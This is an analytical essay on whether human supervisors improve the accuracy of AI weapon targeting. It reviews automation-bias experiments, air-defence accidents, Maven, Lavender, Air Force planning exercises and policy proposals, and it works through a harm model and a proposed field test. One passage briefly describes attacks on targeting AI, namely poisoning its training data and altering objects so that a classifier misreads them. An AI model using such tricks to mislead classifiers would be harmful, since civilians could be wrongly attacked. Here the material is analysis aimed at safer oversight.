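Sparrow and Henschke think many future teams will be "minotaurs", in which AI makes the decisions and people do the physical work. AI has advanced faster than robotics, so decisions are often easier to automate than physical work. In Amazon's warehouses, software decides which items people fetch. In a navy, they argue, AI could choose routes and rank targets while sailors load weapons and repair engines.

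They also doubt that identifying lawful targets always requires human understanding. In a particular battle, every enemy tank or submarine may be a legitimate target, and they believe that existing AI can distinguish these from civilian objects. They offer examples from civilian work, but no experiment in which a machine commanded soldiers.

In the podcast, Sparrow points out that a machine can take control without any change in the official hierarchy. If an air-defence system ranks threats and hardly anyone dares to overrule it, the officer is only formally in command. Scharre shares this worry and says some tasks may belong to people even if machines do them better. That is an ethical claim, so a test of accuracy could neither support nor refute it. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he also said war might eventually become too fast for people to manage, though perhaps not for several decades.

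### Are soldiers a good standard?

The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. His reasons were that a robot need not shoot first to protect itself and does not act from fear or revenge. It could also combine more sensor data than a person can, and report violations by its own side. He proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack that broke its rules.

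Arkin cited a survey of American troops in Iraq in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect. The survey is good evidence that soldiers are a flawed standard, but it does not show that a robot could recognise a civilian, which it would have to do before any governor could protect one.

Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, makes a similar case from law and psychology. He argues that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls their emotions, whereas real soldiers are subject to bias, stress and exhaustion. He rejects the idea that an autonomous weapon decides to kill, because people have already decided what kinds of target it will attack. He therefore prefers "meaningful human certification" of weapons to "meaningful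 human control" over them.

Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually follow the law better than soldiers do. But his psychological evidence is about people, and his claim about the weapons is a forecast. In his 2025 reply to critics, he agrees that such forecasts deserve scepticism because they nearly always come from companies with a financial interest. His evidence also counts against human supervisors, because a frightened or tired soldier may be as bad at checking a machine's decision as at making their own.

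Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, warns that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She adds that human control can itself be dangerous. For example, when a catapult launches an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier, the flight manual tells pilots to watch closely but stay out of the loop, because the computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than they can. The pilots are still responsible for the aircraft. Kahn does not want to remove people from military decisions, and thinks armed forces are unusually well placed to reduce over-reliance on automation because they control their operators' training and procedures.

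### Experiments on military tasks

Four experiments have tested people with AI or simpler automated aids on tasks resembling parts of targeting:

- *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009)
- *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007)
- *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024)
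- *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024)

All four observed people deciding without help, but none was designed to find out whether the team beat the AI alone.

| Experiment | Participants | Task | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 24 | Tell friendly soldiers from enemies | No comparison |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 | Match friendly units to enemy targets | No comparison, but the aid was right 60% or 80% of the time by design |
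| Holbrook and colleagues | Over 500 | Tell enemies from civilians | No comparison, but the advice was random, so it was right about half the time |
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 | Tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones | No comparison |

Wang and colleagues studied a device that sends a signal to a soldier's transponder. If the transponder answers, the device identifies the soldier as a friend. If it does not, the device reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with broken equipment. The researchers told half of the participants how reliable the device was, and they adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately than the other half. Participants who trusted the device more relied on it more, but their beliefs about its reliability did not predict their reliance.

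Rovira and colleagues compared aids that organised information with aids that recommended a decision. Reliable aids of both kinds made people faster. When a more reliable aid made a mistake, people's accuracy fell further if it had recommended a decision than if it had organised information. Less reliable aids of both kinds did harm. The researchers advise designers who cannot guarantee perfect recommendations to let users inspect the raw data. That may be too strict as a general rule, because an aid that is seldom wrong can lead to fewer bad decisions overall even if each of its mistakes does more damage.

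Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed people images of enemies and civilians, then asked them to identify one as an enemy or civilian and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people usually reversed their decision, and their accuracy fell substantially. For example, someone who is right 70% of the time alone and gives way in two-thirds of disagreements would be right about 57% of the time after hearing from the robot. That is still better than the robot alone, which is right half the time.

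The participants were not soldiers with experience of the system, and no army would knowingly buy a system that gives random advice. The experiment shows that people can defer to useless advice even when deciding whether to kill, but not how often trained operators would do so with a good system.

In a survey by Horowitz and Kahn, people in nine countries identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If the same is true of soldiers, a short introductory course could make over-reliance worse. But the sample represented the general public, and the survey compared people who already knew different amounts about AI, which does not show what training would do.

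### The Air Force's planning exercises

In 2025 the US Air Force held a series of exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which software suggested plans to officers managing an air battle. After the second exercise, the Air Force said the software had produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' programs had each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

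A person reviewing 6,000 plans in an hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so the plans would need to be filtered first, probably by more software. At a conference that September, Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, said the AI's plans were not necessarily completely viable.

The Air Force announced better results after the third exercise. It said that 97% of the best program's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of people's plans, and that people took about 19 minutes. These claims come from a press release rather than a published dataset that others could check. Choosing the best program after the exercise makes the machines look better, since some of its lead over the other programs may have been luck. The percentages also depend heavily on who judged the plans and whether the judges knew which ones came from software.

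Despite the exercises' name, the headline figures compare machines with people and include no score for officers choosing among the machine's plans. If 97% of the plans really were sound, an officer who rejected plans would have to recognise the unsound 3% very reliably to improve on the software.

### Three wrong aircraft and a false alarm

Air defence has the longest record of people supervising weapons that can fire by themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system misclassified the Tornado as a missile aimed at radars, and the equipment that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed. The operator had less than ten seconds, according to a 2026 report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI).

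The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Before the F/A-18 was hit, an officer ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. Because a target was already in the system, the order caused the battery to fire automatically. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

In his CNAS report, Scharre describes people as in the loop both times. But according to ARI, nobody approved the attack on the F/A-18, so the battery behaved more like a weapon that fires unless someone stops it. Scharre blames "unwarranted trust" in the automation. He also believes that human control prevented a worse disaster, because crews could halt the system once they saw it malfunctioning. This is plausible, and the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose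 pilot destroyed the radar. But nobody can observe how many aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have shot down.

People have also overruled accurate automation. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. Kahn and colleagues contrast the Army, which favoured the Patriot system's output, with the Navy, which favoured the Aegis operator's judgement. Their comparison suggests that training and doctrine influence which kind of error a team makes, and that neither approach prevents all errors.

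The best-known case of a person correctly overruling a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer. In September 1983, a warning system reported that five American nuclear missiles were on their way. Petrov drew on knowledge of strategy that the system did not have. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

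He also had minutes to think, whereas the Patriot operator had seconds. His success and the Patriot crews' failures can't show how often supervisors are right, because cases become famous for their consequences and few people hear about an operator who quietly cancels a false alarm.

### Accuracy figures for Maven and Lavender

The American system Maven uses AI to find objects in images and other intelligence. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84% of the time. The version of Maven tested did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in snow.

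The figures do not include a score for soldiers using Maven. If the soldiers and Maven made independent errors, at least one of them would identify about 94% of the tanks (1 − 0.16 × 0.40). If Maven recognised only tanks that the soldiers also recognised, the figure would stay at 84%. We cannot tell from Bloomberg's numbers which case is closer to the truth or, without a false-alarm rate, how often either would mistake a lorry for a tank.

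Speed is probably Maven's clearest advantage. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 people using it could match the work of a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. If both groups handled the same number of targets, the smaller one had about a hundredth as much staff time for each target.

ARI calls Maven the clearest available example of automated target recognition improving accuracy. But its report gives no accuracy figures, and its source for Maven's speed is a 2016 study, published the year before Maven began. According to the report, Maven's image recognition had been trained mainly on data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was of little use there until the developers added satellite images of Ukraine.

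Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly rated people instead of objects. In April 2024 *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said a check of a sample had found the system right about 90% of the time. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack, mainly to check that the target was a man.

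If the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. Checking a target's sex would catch only the women among them. It would miss a policeman or a man with the same name as a militant, so this kind of supervision could have left the list almost as inaccurate as before. The 90% is a positive predictive value from an unpublished check, and it would depend on how the army defined a militant.

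The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and confirm that it was lawful. Neither the magazine nor the military has published case-by-case data showing how often analysts rejected a name or whether those rejections were correct.

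### AI targeting in 2026 and American policy

The United States used AI in its 2026 war against Iran. According to ARI, press reports said Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude built into it, helped American forces strike targets faster than people could have without it. The group says these operations also produced documented targeting errors, and that it is unclear whether analysts could really assess the AI's recommendations. It cites a letter in which senators asked the Pentagon about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties.

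ARI's account relies on other people's reporting, and not all of its references support it. ARI cites works from 2014 and 2016 for the claim that recent reporting shows AI speeding up targeting. The report also doesn't establish whether AI or people chose the wrong targets, or whether an analyst approved a mistake they could have caught. Without these details, the war is evidence that armed forces rely on these systems, but it can't be used to judge how accurate people and AI are together.

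American policy does not require a person to approve every attack. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Kahn thinks the wording is deliberate, because it can apply to many kinds of system and keeps people responsible for all of them.

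People disagree about how to revise the directive. Deveraux (2026) argues that the Pentagon should worry less about what an operator can do after switching a weapon on, and should define the judgement that people must exercise throughout the process. A commander's choice of area, time and type of target could then count as human judgement even if nobody saw the final attack.

The Pentagon is also adopting AI quickly, and its January 2026 strategy calls for doing so at "wartime speed". In a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon sought unrestricted use of the company's models, while Anthropic wanted to keep certain safeguards. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

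ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule, and defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt. In its report, ARI argues that people need at least three seconds to gain a minimal understanding of a situation, and that more time helps up to about seven seconds. One of the two studies it cites as evidence tested drivers of automated cars.

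A five-second delay would not have been enough to prevent the Patriot accidents. The operator who fired on the Tornado had up to ten seconds, and ARI itself says that at ten seconds or less the difference between automatic and manual operation became meaningless. Patriot might also qualify for the defensive exemption. The delay could still help an operator who already understood the situation and only needed a moment to stop the weapon. A simulator study could test this cheaply by giving trained operators different amounts of time and comparing their decisions with those of the same system firing by itself.

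## Do the findings from other fields carry over to targeting?

No military experiment described so far scores soldiers, an AI and the two together on the same targets. People who argue about supervised weapons therefore have to borrow results from other fields. Some use them to argue against supervision, and their argument has four premises:

1. On decision tasks, a human-AI team does worse than an AI that is better at the task than the person.
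2. Choosing targets is a decision task.
3. AI is better at it than soldiers, or soon will be.
4. People who supervise weapons will behave like the people in the experiments.

If all four are true, adding a supervisor to a weapon will usually lead to more mistakes. Heller makes the fullest case of this kind, though he relies more on the psychology of soldiers than on experiments with teams.

### Is targeting like the tasks in the experiments?

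In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, when the AI was better than the person at the task, teams did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. But if results in those cases varied as much as they did across the whole review, about 31% of the teams would still have beaten the AI. The researchers also warn that the tasks and arrangements in the studies they reviewed may not be typical of real use. They left out tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone, such as searching thousands of hours of video and then phoning a patrol to confirm what it shows.

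Some parts of targeting resemble the tasks in these studies more than others do. An operator may have to recognise an object, judge whether the law allows an attack on it, and judge whether the attack would harm too many civilians.

Heller argues that much of the law depends on recognising visible signs. A soldier in enemy uniform is normally a lawful target whatever he is thinking, and he surrenders by doing something others can see, such as raising his hands or waving a white flag. Whether someone is wearing the uniform or making one of these gestures has a right answer, so findings from reading X-rays and screening baggage may carry over to these judgements.

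Civilians who join the fighting are harder to judge. They lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, for example by firing at the enemy or delivering ammunition to the front line. Their motive usually doesn't matter, but Heller accepts that it sometimes does. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a frightened mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her two children to stop playing with toy guns. Heller thinks a person could understand this scene better than a machine if the guns look real and her words are unclear. He adds that a terrified new recruit who has not slept for 36 hours may not understand it any better.

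The law also forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Experts disagree on how to apply this rule, known as proportionality. *Unreliable Protection* (2020) reports an experiment with legal and moral experts from 11 countries, officers from two countries, and lay people. The sample included 289 academics and 234 officers, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. Experts and officers responded to the facts that should matter, but the experts did not converge on how many civilian deaths were acceptable. *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment, concludes that the findings cast serious doubt on experts' ability to give practical guidance.

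Without an agreed answer, nobody can score how accurately a soldier, an AI or a team judges proportionality. Heller replies that people may be no better at it than machines. That may be true, but he also says that an autonomous weapon must comply with the law at least as well as soldiers do, and nobody can show that it does when the correct application of the rule is disputed. Researchers could still check one part of the judgement, the forecast of how many civilians an attack will kill. The problem also doesn't arise in some attacks, such as shooting down a missile or sinking a submarine with no civilians nearby.

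### Is the AI better, and will supervisors make it worse?

There is little public evidence that AI recognises battlefield targets better than soldiers do. Heller cites a system that sorted photographs of consumer products into a thousand categories with almost 95% accuracy, and a scanner that recognises certain weapons with similar certainty. Neither had to find an enemy who was hiding. Soldiers correctly identified tanks more often than Maven did, according to Bloomberg figures repeated in the Kyiv Independent's *Project Maven AI having mixed results on Ukraine's battlefields*. Those figures are at least two years old, and AI has improved quickly since then. AI will probably overtake soldiers at recognising vehicles in clear images, if it hasn't already, but this would not make it better at judging the scene with the toy guns.

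Military training does not seem to remove the biases in judgement that psychologists find in other people. Heller describes a 1993 study in which naval air-defence officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six 18-minute scenarios. The officers neglected how common real threats were and how reliable each source was, and experienced officers did so as much as trainees. Because the officers made the judgements themselves, the study does not show how well they would supervise an AI.

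Heller expects supervisors to become more complacent as weapons become more accurate. But complacency by itself cannot make a team less accurate than the AI alone. Suppose an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and an alert operator catches half of its errors, so the team is wrong in 5%. If a better AI is wrong in 2% of cases and a complacent operator catches only a tenth of its errors, the team is wrong in 1.8%. The operator now helps very little, but the team is still slightly more accurate than the AI alone.

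A supervisor who rejects correct decisions makes a weapon less accurate. Heller cites the American destroyer *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker in 2017 after its captain refused to trust a new navigation system because it was "glitchy". TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a pilot who, during tests by the Pentagon's research agency, turned off an AI assistant before it could help. These single cases don't show how often trained operators overrule a machine that is right, and that rate matters more to the argument than any measure of complacency.

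The rate will also depend on the job. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, an official named Cropsey says operators can second-guess an AI if its task is narrow enough that they know roughly what its answer should look like. This is his opinion rather than a test result, but it fits the experiments in which people did best when they had an independent way to check.

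The argument against supervision is therefore convincing for a weapon that recognises a well-defined object better than its operator can, when the operator has only the same images to judge from. It is much weaker for other weapons.

### Does the argument for teams do any better?

Those who say that teams are best also assume that people and machines make different mistakes, that a team can use this difference, and that operators in war will have the time and information to do so.

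Good evidence shows that humans and AI make different mistakes on everyday photographs, but the evidence from breast screening is mixed. Nobody has published the case-by-case targeting results needed to measure how much their mistakes overlap.

The different strengths of people and machines mean that a better team is possible, but there is less evidence that teams can make use of them. The clearest gains in other fields came from combining separate judgements statistically, or from giving people and AI separate cases. Results were worse when people saw the AI's answer and then decided, which is how most targeting software is supposed to work.

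Armed forces and their suppliers believe in human supervision. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said an operator always makes the final decision to strike, and one said this was to protect civilians. These companies know the battlefield well, but they gave no figures for how often operators stop a bad strike.

### How does war differ from a clinic or an airport?

After a biopsy, a doctor usually learns whether an AI was right about a tumour. After an air strike, the evidence may lie under rubble, and the army that attacked often decides who counts as a militant. If an operator rejects a target, nobody may ever find out who that person was. This lack of feedback makes it harder for supervisors to learn when to trust an AI, which weakens the case for teams. But it also makes it harder to show that the AI is accurate enough to work alone, so it doesn't clearly favour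 teams or AI alone.

Unlike tumours, enemies try to fool whoever is looking for them. ARI describes two ways to attack an AI. An enemy could tamper with its training data so that it learns to mistake civilian vehicles for military ones. Or they could change the object itself, as researchers did when they put tape on a stop sign and an image classifier read it as a speed limit. A person who saw the sign would not be fooled, so supervision helps against this kind of trick, provided that the operator sees the image and not just the AI's label. A supervisor offers little protection against tricks that also work on people, such as fighters disguising themselves as civilians. Heller points out that fighters have done this for centuries, and would probably have stopped if soldiers could usually tell.

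Conditions also change faster in war than in a hospital. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experimental program that looked for a missile. It performed well in perfect conditions, but after a small change it was right about 25% of the time, while its confidence stayed at 90%. This is a reason to have a person check the images. It also shows a weakness of deferral, because a system that gave people only the cases where its confidence was below 80% would have decided these cases itself. However, people may not do well on unfamiliar cases either, since they did not outperform the AI on them in earlier experiments.

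The share of real targets varies widely. In a naval battle most of the ships in an area may be lawful targets, while in a city perhaps one person in several hundred is. Baggage screeners who seldom saw a threat became reluctant to stop a bag, which is dangerous at an airport. An operator who became reluctant to approve attacks for the same reason would protect civilians. But a low share of real targets in the area makes operators more careful only if real targets are also rare among the cases they review. If software has already filtered the list and most of the names on it are right, operators will get used to approving attacks.

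Whether a human supervisor can prevent an error depends partly on how much time there is, and accounts of the same accident can differ on this. ARI says that the Patriot operator who shot down the British Tornado had less than ten seconds. Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, cites a British accident summary that puts it at about a minute. Hardly any supervisor could have helped in ten seconds, but a well-trained one might have in a minute.

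Planning an attack leaves much more room for review. In the second of the Air Force's planning exercises, staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. An officer who spent a minute checking each of those ten would finish in just over ten minutes, still sooner than the staff. By contrast, if an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can supervise the weapon. ARI calls this the best case for autonomy but notes that nobody could recall the weapon.

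Supervisors may know things that the weapon's sensors cannot detect. Extra information of this kind helped hotline staff correct faulty scores, and it is the best reason to expect people to improve targeting. But the information has to reach them. During the 2026 war with Iran, the American military missed a note saying that one of its targets was a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days, and the Wall Street Journal warned that the mechanisms for human review were underfunded. Some targeting experts now want software to compare targets with public maps and flag anything odd for a person to check. Once information is in a database, a machine can use it too, so supervisors' lasting advantage is in knowing things that nobody has recorded.

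Finally, false alarms are much more serious in targeting than in most other fields. A woman who is wrongly recalled after a mammogram has more tests, and a customer whose card is wrongly blocked can complain, but nobody can reverse a strike on the wrong house. This favours a human veto, but it equally favours setting the AI to select only the clearest targets.

### An example with 1,000 people

Suppose an AI assesses 1,000 people, of whom 100 are lawful targets. It has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, so it selects 90 people correctly and 45 wrongly. An operator then reviews the 135 selections.

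Suppose an AI selects 90 lawful targets and 45 people who are not lawful targets. One operator judges each person independently of the AI, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. On average, this operator approves 72 of the lawful targets and 4.5 of the others. A second operator can't tell the two groups apart and rejects 20% of each, which leaves 72 lawful targets and 36 others. Both operators reject 18 lawful targets, but the first saves an average of 40.5 people from a wrongful attack, while the second saves only 9.

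Which arrangement is best depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with missing a lawful target. Call this ratio w. The total harm is then

harm = lawful targets missed + w × wrongful attacks

The table adds two options that people often leave out of this comparison. One is the AI with a stricter threshold that gives the same 4.5 wrongful attacks as the independent operator, and the other is not attacking at all.

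| Arrangement | Lawful targets attacked | Wrongful attacks | Harm if w = 0.25 | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 45 | 21 | 55 | 235 | 910 |
| AI alone, stricter threshold | 64 | 4.5 | 37 | 41 | 59 | 126 |
| Independent veto | 72 | 4.5 | 29 | 33 | 51 | 118 |
| Veto that rejects 20% of each group | 72 | 36 | 37 | 64 | 208 | 748 |
| No attack | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

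The independent veto does less harm than the AI at its original threshold whenever w is above 0.44 (18 divided by 40.5). Anyone who thinks killing the wrong person is at least half as bad as letting a lawful target go should prefer the veto. Using the stricter threshold instead could provide much, but not all, of the benefit.

The operator who rejects 20% of each group is never the best choice. When w is below 2, the AI does less harm alone. When w is above 2, the operator reduces the harm, but only because the AI's selections do more harm than good, and the army would do better not to attack. Because this operator can't tell right selections from wrong ones, their review doesn't make an attack worth carrying out, though it may make the attack look more carefully considered.

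Not attacking is better than even the independent veto when w is above 16. If only 10 of the 1,000 people were lawful targets, that threshold would fall to about 1.5, because the veto would leave about 7 correct selections and 5 wrong ones.

### Reasons for human control that do not depend on accuracy

Some people would want a person to decide even if an AI made fewer mistakes. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, argued that taking a life is so serious that a human being should "decide afresh" each time. Heller's view that people have already made the decision only partly answers Heyns, because those people chose a type of target without knowing who would be there. An operator who approves names from a list every few seconds isn't really deciding afresh either, so if Heyns is right, armies need to give people much more than a veto.

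Others say that a machine that kills someone fails to respect that person's dignity. The philosopher MacIntosh replies that most people would choose a good robot that kills only those who deserve it over a bad human who kills someone who doesn't. Robert Sparrow, who opposes autonomous weapons, accepts that there would be a strong case for them if they killed fewer non-combatants than soldiers do. Three other critics think that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might outweigh their moral objection. So even some opponents weigh dignity against lives, and dignity could still be decisive if the difference in deaths were small.

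Even with a human supervisor, a court may have no one to hold responsible, as Coco shows. An operator who sees that a weapon has chosen a civilian and deliberately lets it fire could be guilty of a war crime, but one who trusted the machine too much to notice the mistake may lack the state of mind that the crime requires. Automation bias could therefore leave a victim without protection or justice. Coco recommends changes to the law, organisations and technology to counter the bias. Heller thinks that critics exaggerate the problem, and that autonomous weapons are not very different from human soldiers in this respect.

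Heller is most persuaded by the objection that replacing soldiers with machines makes it easier for a democracy to go to war, because fewer of its own people will die. He adds that most modern weapons have had the same effect. This objection does not support human supervision, because a country whose operators sit far from the fighting loses no more soldiers than one whose weapons have no operators.

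Heller also thinks the moral argument can favor autonomous weapons. The law of war requires armed forces to take "constant care" to spare civilians, and he thinks this would oblige a state to use an autonomous weapon that could spare more of them than soldiers could. If he is right, arguments from dignity and responsibility matter most where the difference in accuracy is small or, as is now the case for nearly every weapon, unknown.

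### What would a fair test look like?

An army could test these claims in field exercises with role players and tracked vehicles, so that researchers would know who everybody really was. It would use the same cases for each of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | What happens |
|---|---|
| Soldiers alone | They see the sensor data but no AI output |
| AI alone | Its selections stand, at several thresholds |
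| Advice | Soldiers see the AI's selection, then decide |
| Separate judgements | Soldiers and AI judge separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers |
| Deferral | The AI decides when it is confident and passes on the rest |
| Approval needed | The weapon fires only if an operator agrees |
| Fires unless stopped | The weapon fires unless an operator intervenes |

*Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022) describes three ways to control a weapon: limiting what it can attack, limiting where it can operate, and supervising it while it is in use. Researchers should apply the same limits on targets and locations to every arrangement they compare, including the AI alone. Otherwise they might credit the supervisor with safety that came from the limits.

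Most of the cases should be harmless, as in a real city, and some should involve people who are surrendering. A separate team should have time to study how the soldiers and the AI work, then try to deceive both. The researchers should also change the terrain and weather without warning, and randomly give each operator five seconds, thirty seconds or five minutes. If half the operators could also call a patrol near the target, the test would show how much a supervisor's value depends on outside information.

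Operators need realistic practice with the system before any test. Puscas warns that more complex weapons need more training, and that adding explanations to a screen can make it harder to use. The test should use mistakes the AI makes on its own rather than ones researchers have planted.

The results should separately count attacks on civilians, attacks on friendly troops, attacks on people who were surrendering, and lawful targets missed, so that readers can apply their own value of w. If each arrangement were tested on different cases, researchers would need about 4,700 harmless cases per arrangement to have an 80% chance of telling a wrongful-attack rate of 0.5% from one of 1%. They would need somewhat fewer if all the arrangements were tested on the same cases. Vaccaro and colleagues have called for shared benchmark tasks and a public store of results, which would let several armies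 pool their data, though secrecy makes that difficult.

Proportionality judgments need a separate study because there is no set of correct answers to score them against. Researchers could give officers, an AI and teams the same planned attacks, and check whether their judgments change when only irrelevant details change. They could also compare forecasts of civilian deaths with the actual deaths in past strikes.

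People would probably do better in such a test than in battle, because nobody would be trying to kill them. The AI might do better too, unless its images included the smoke, damage and jamming expected in a war.
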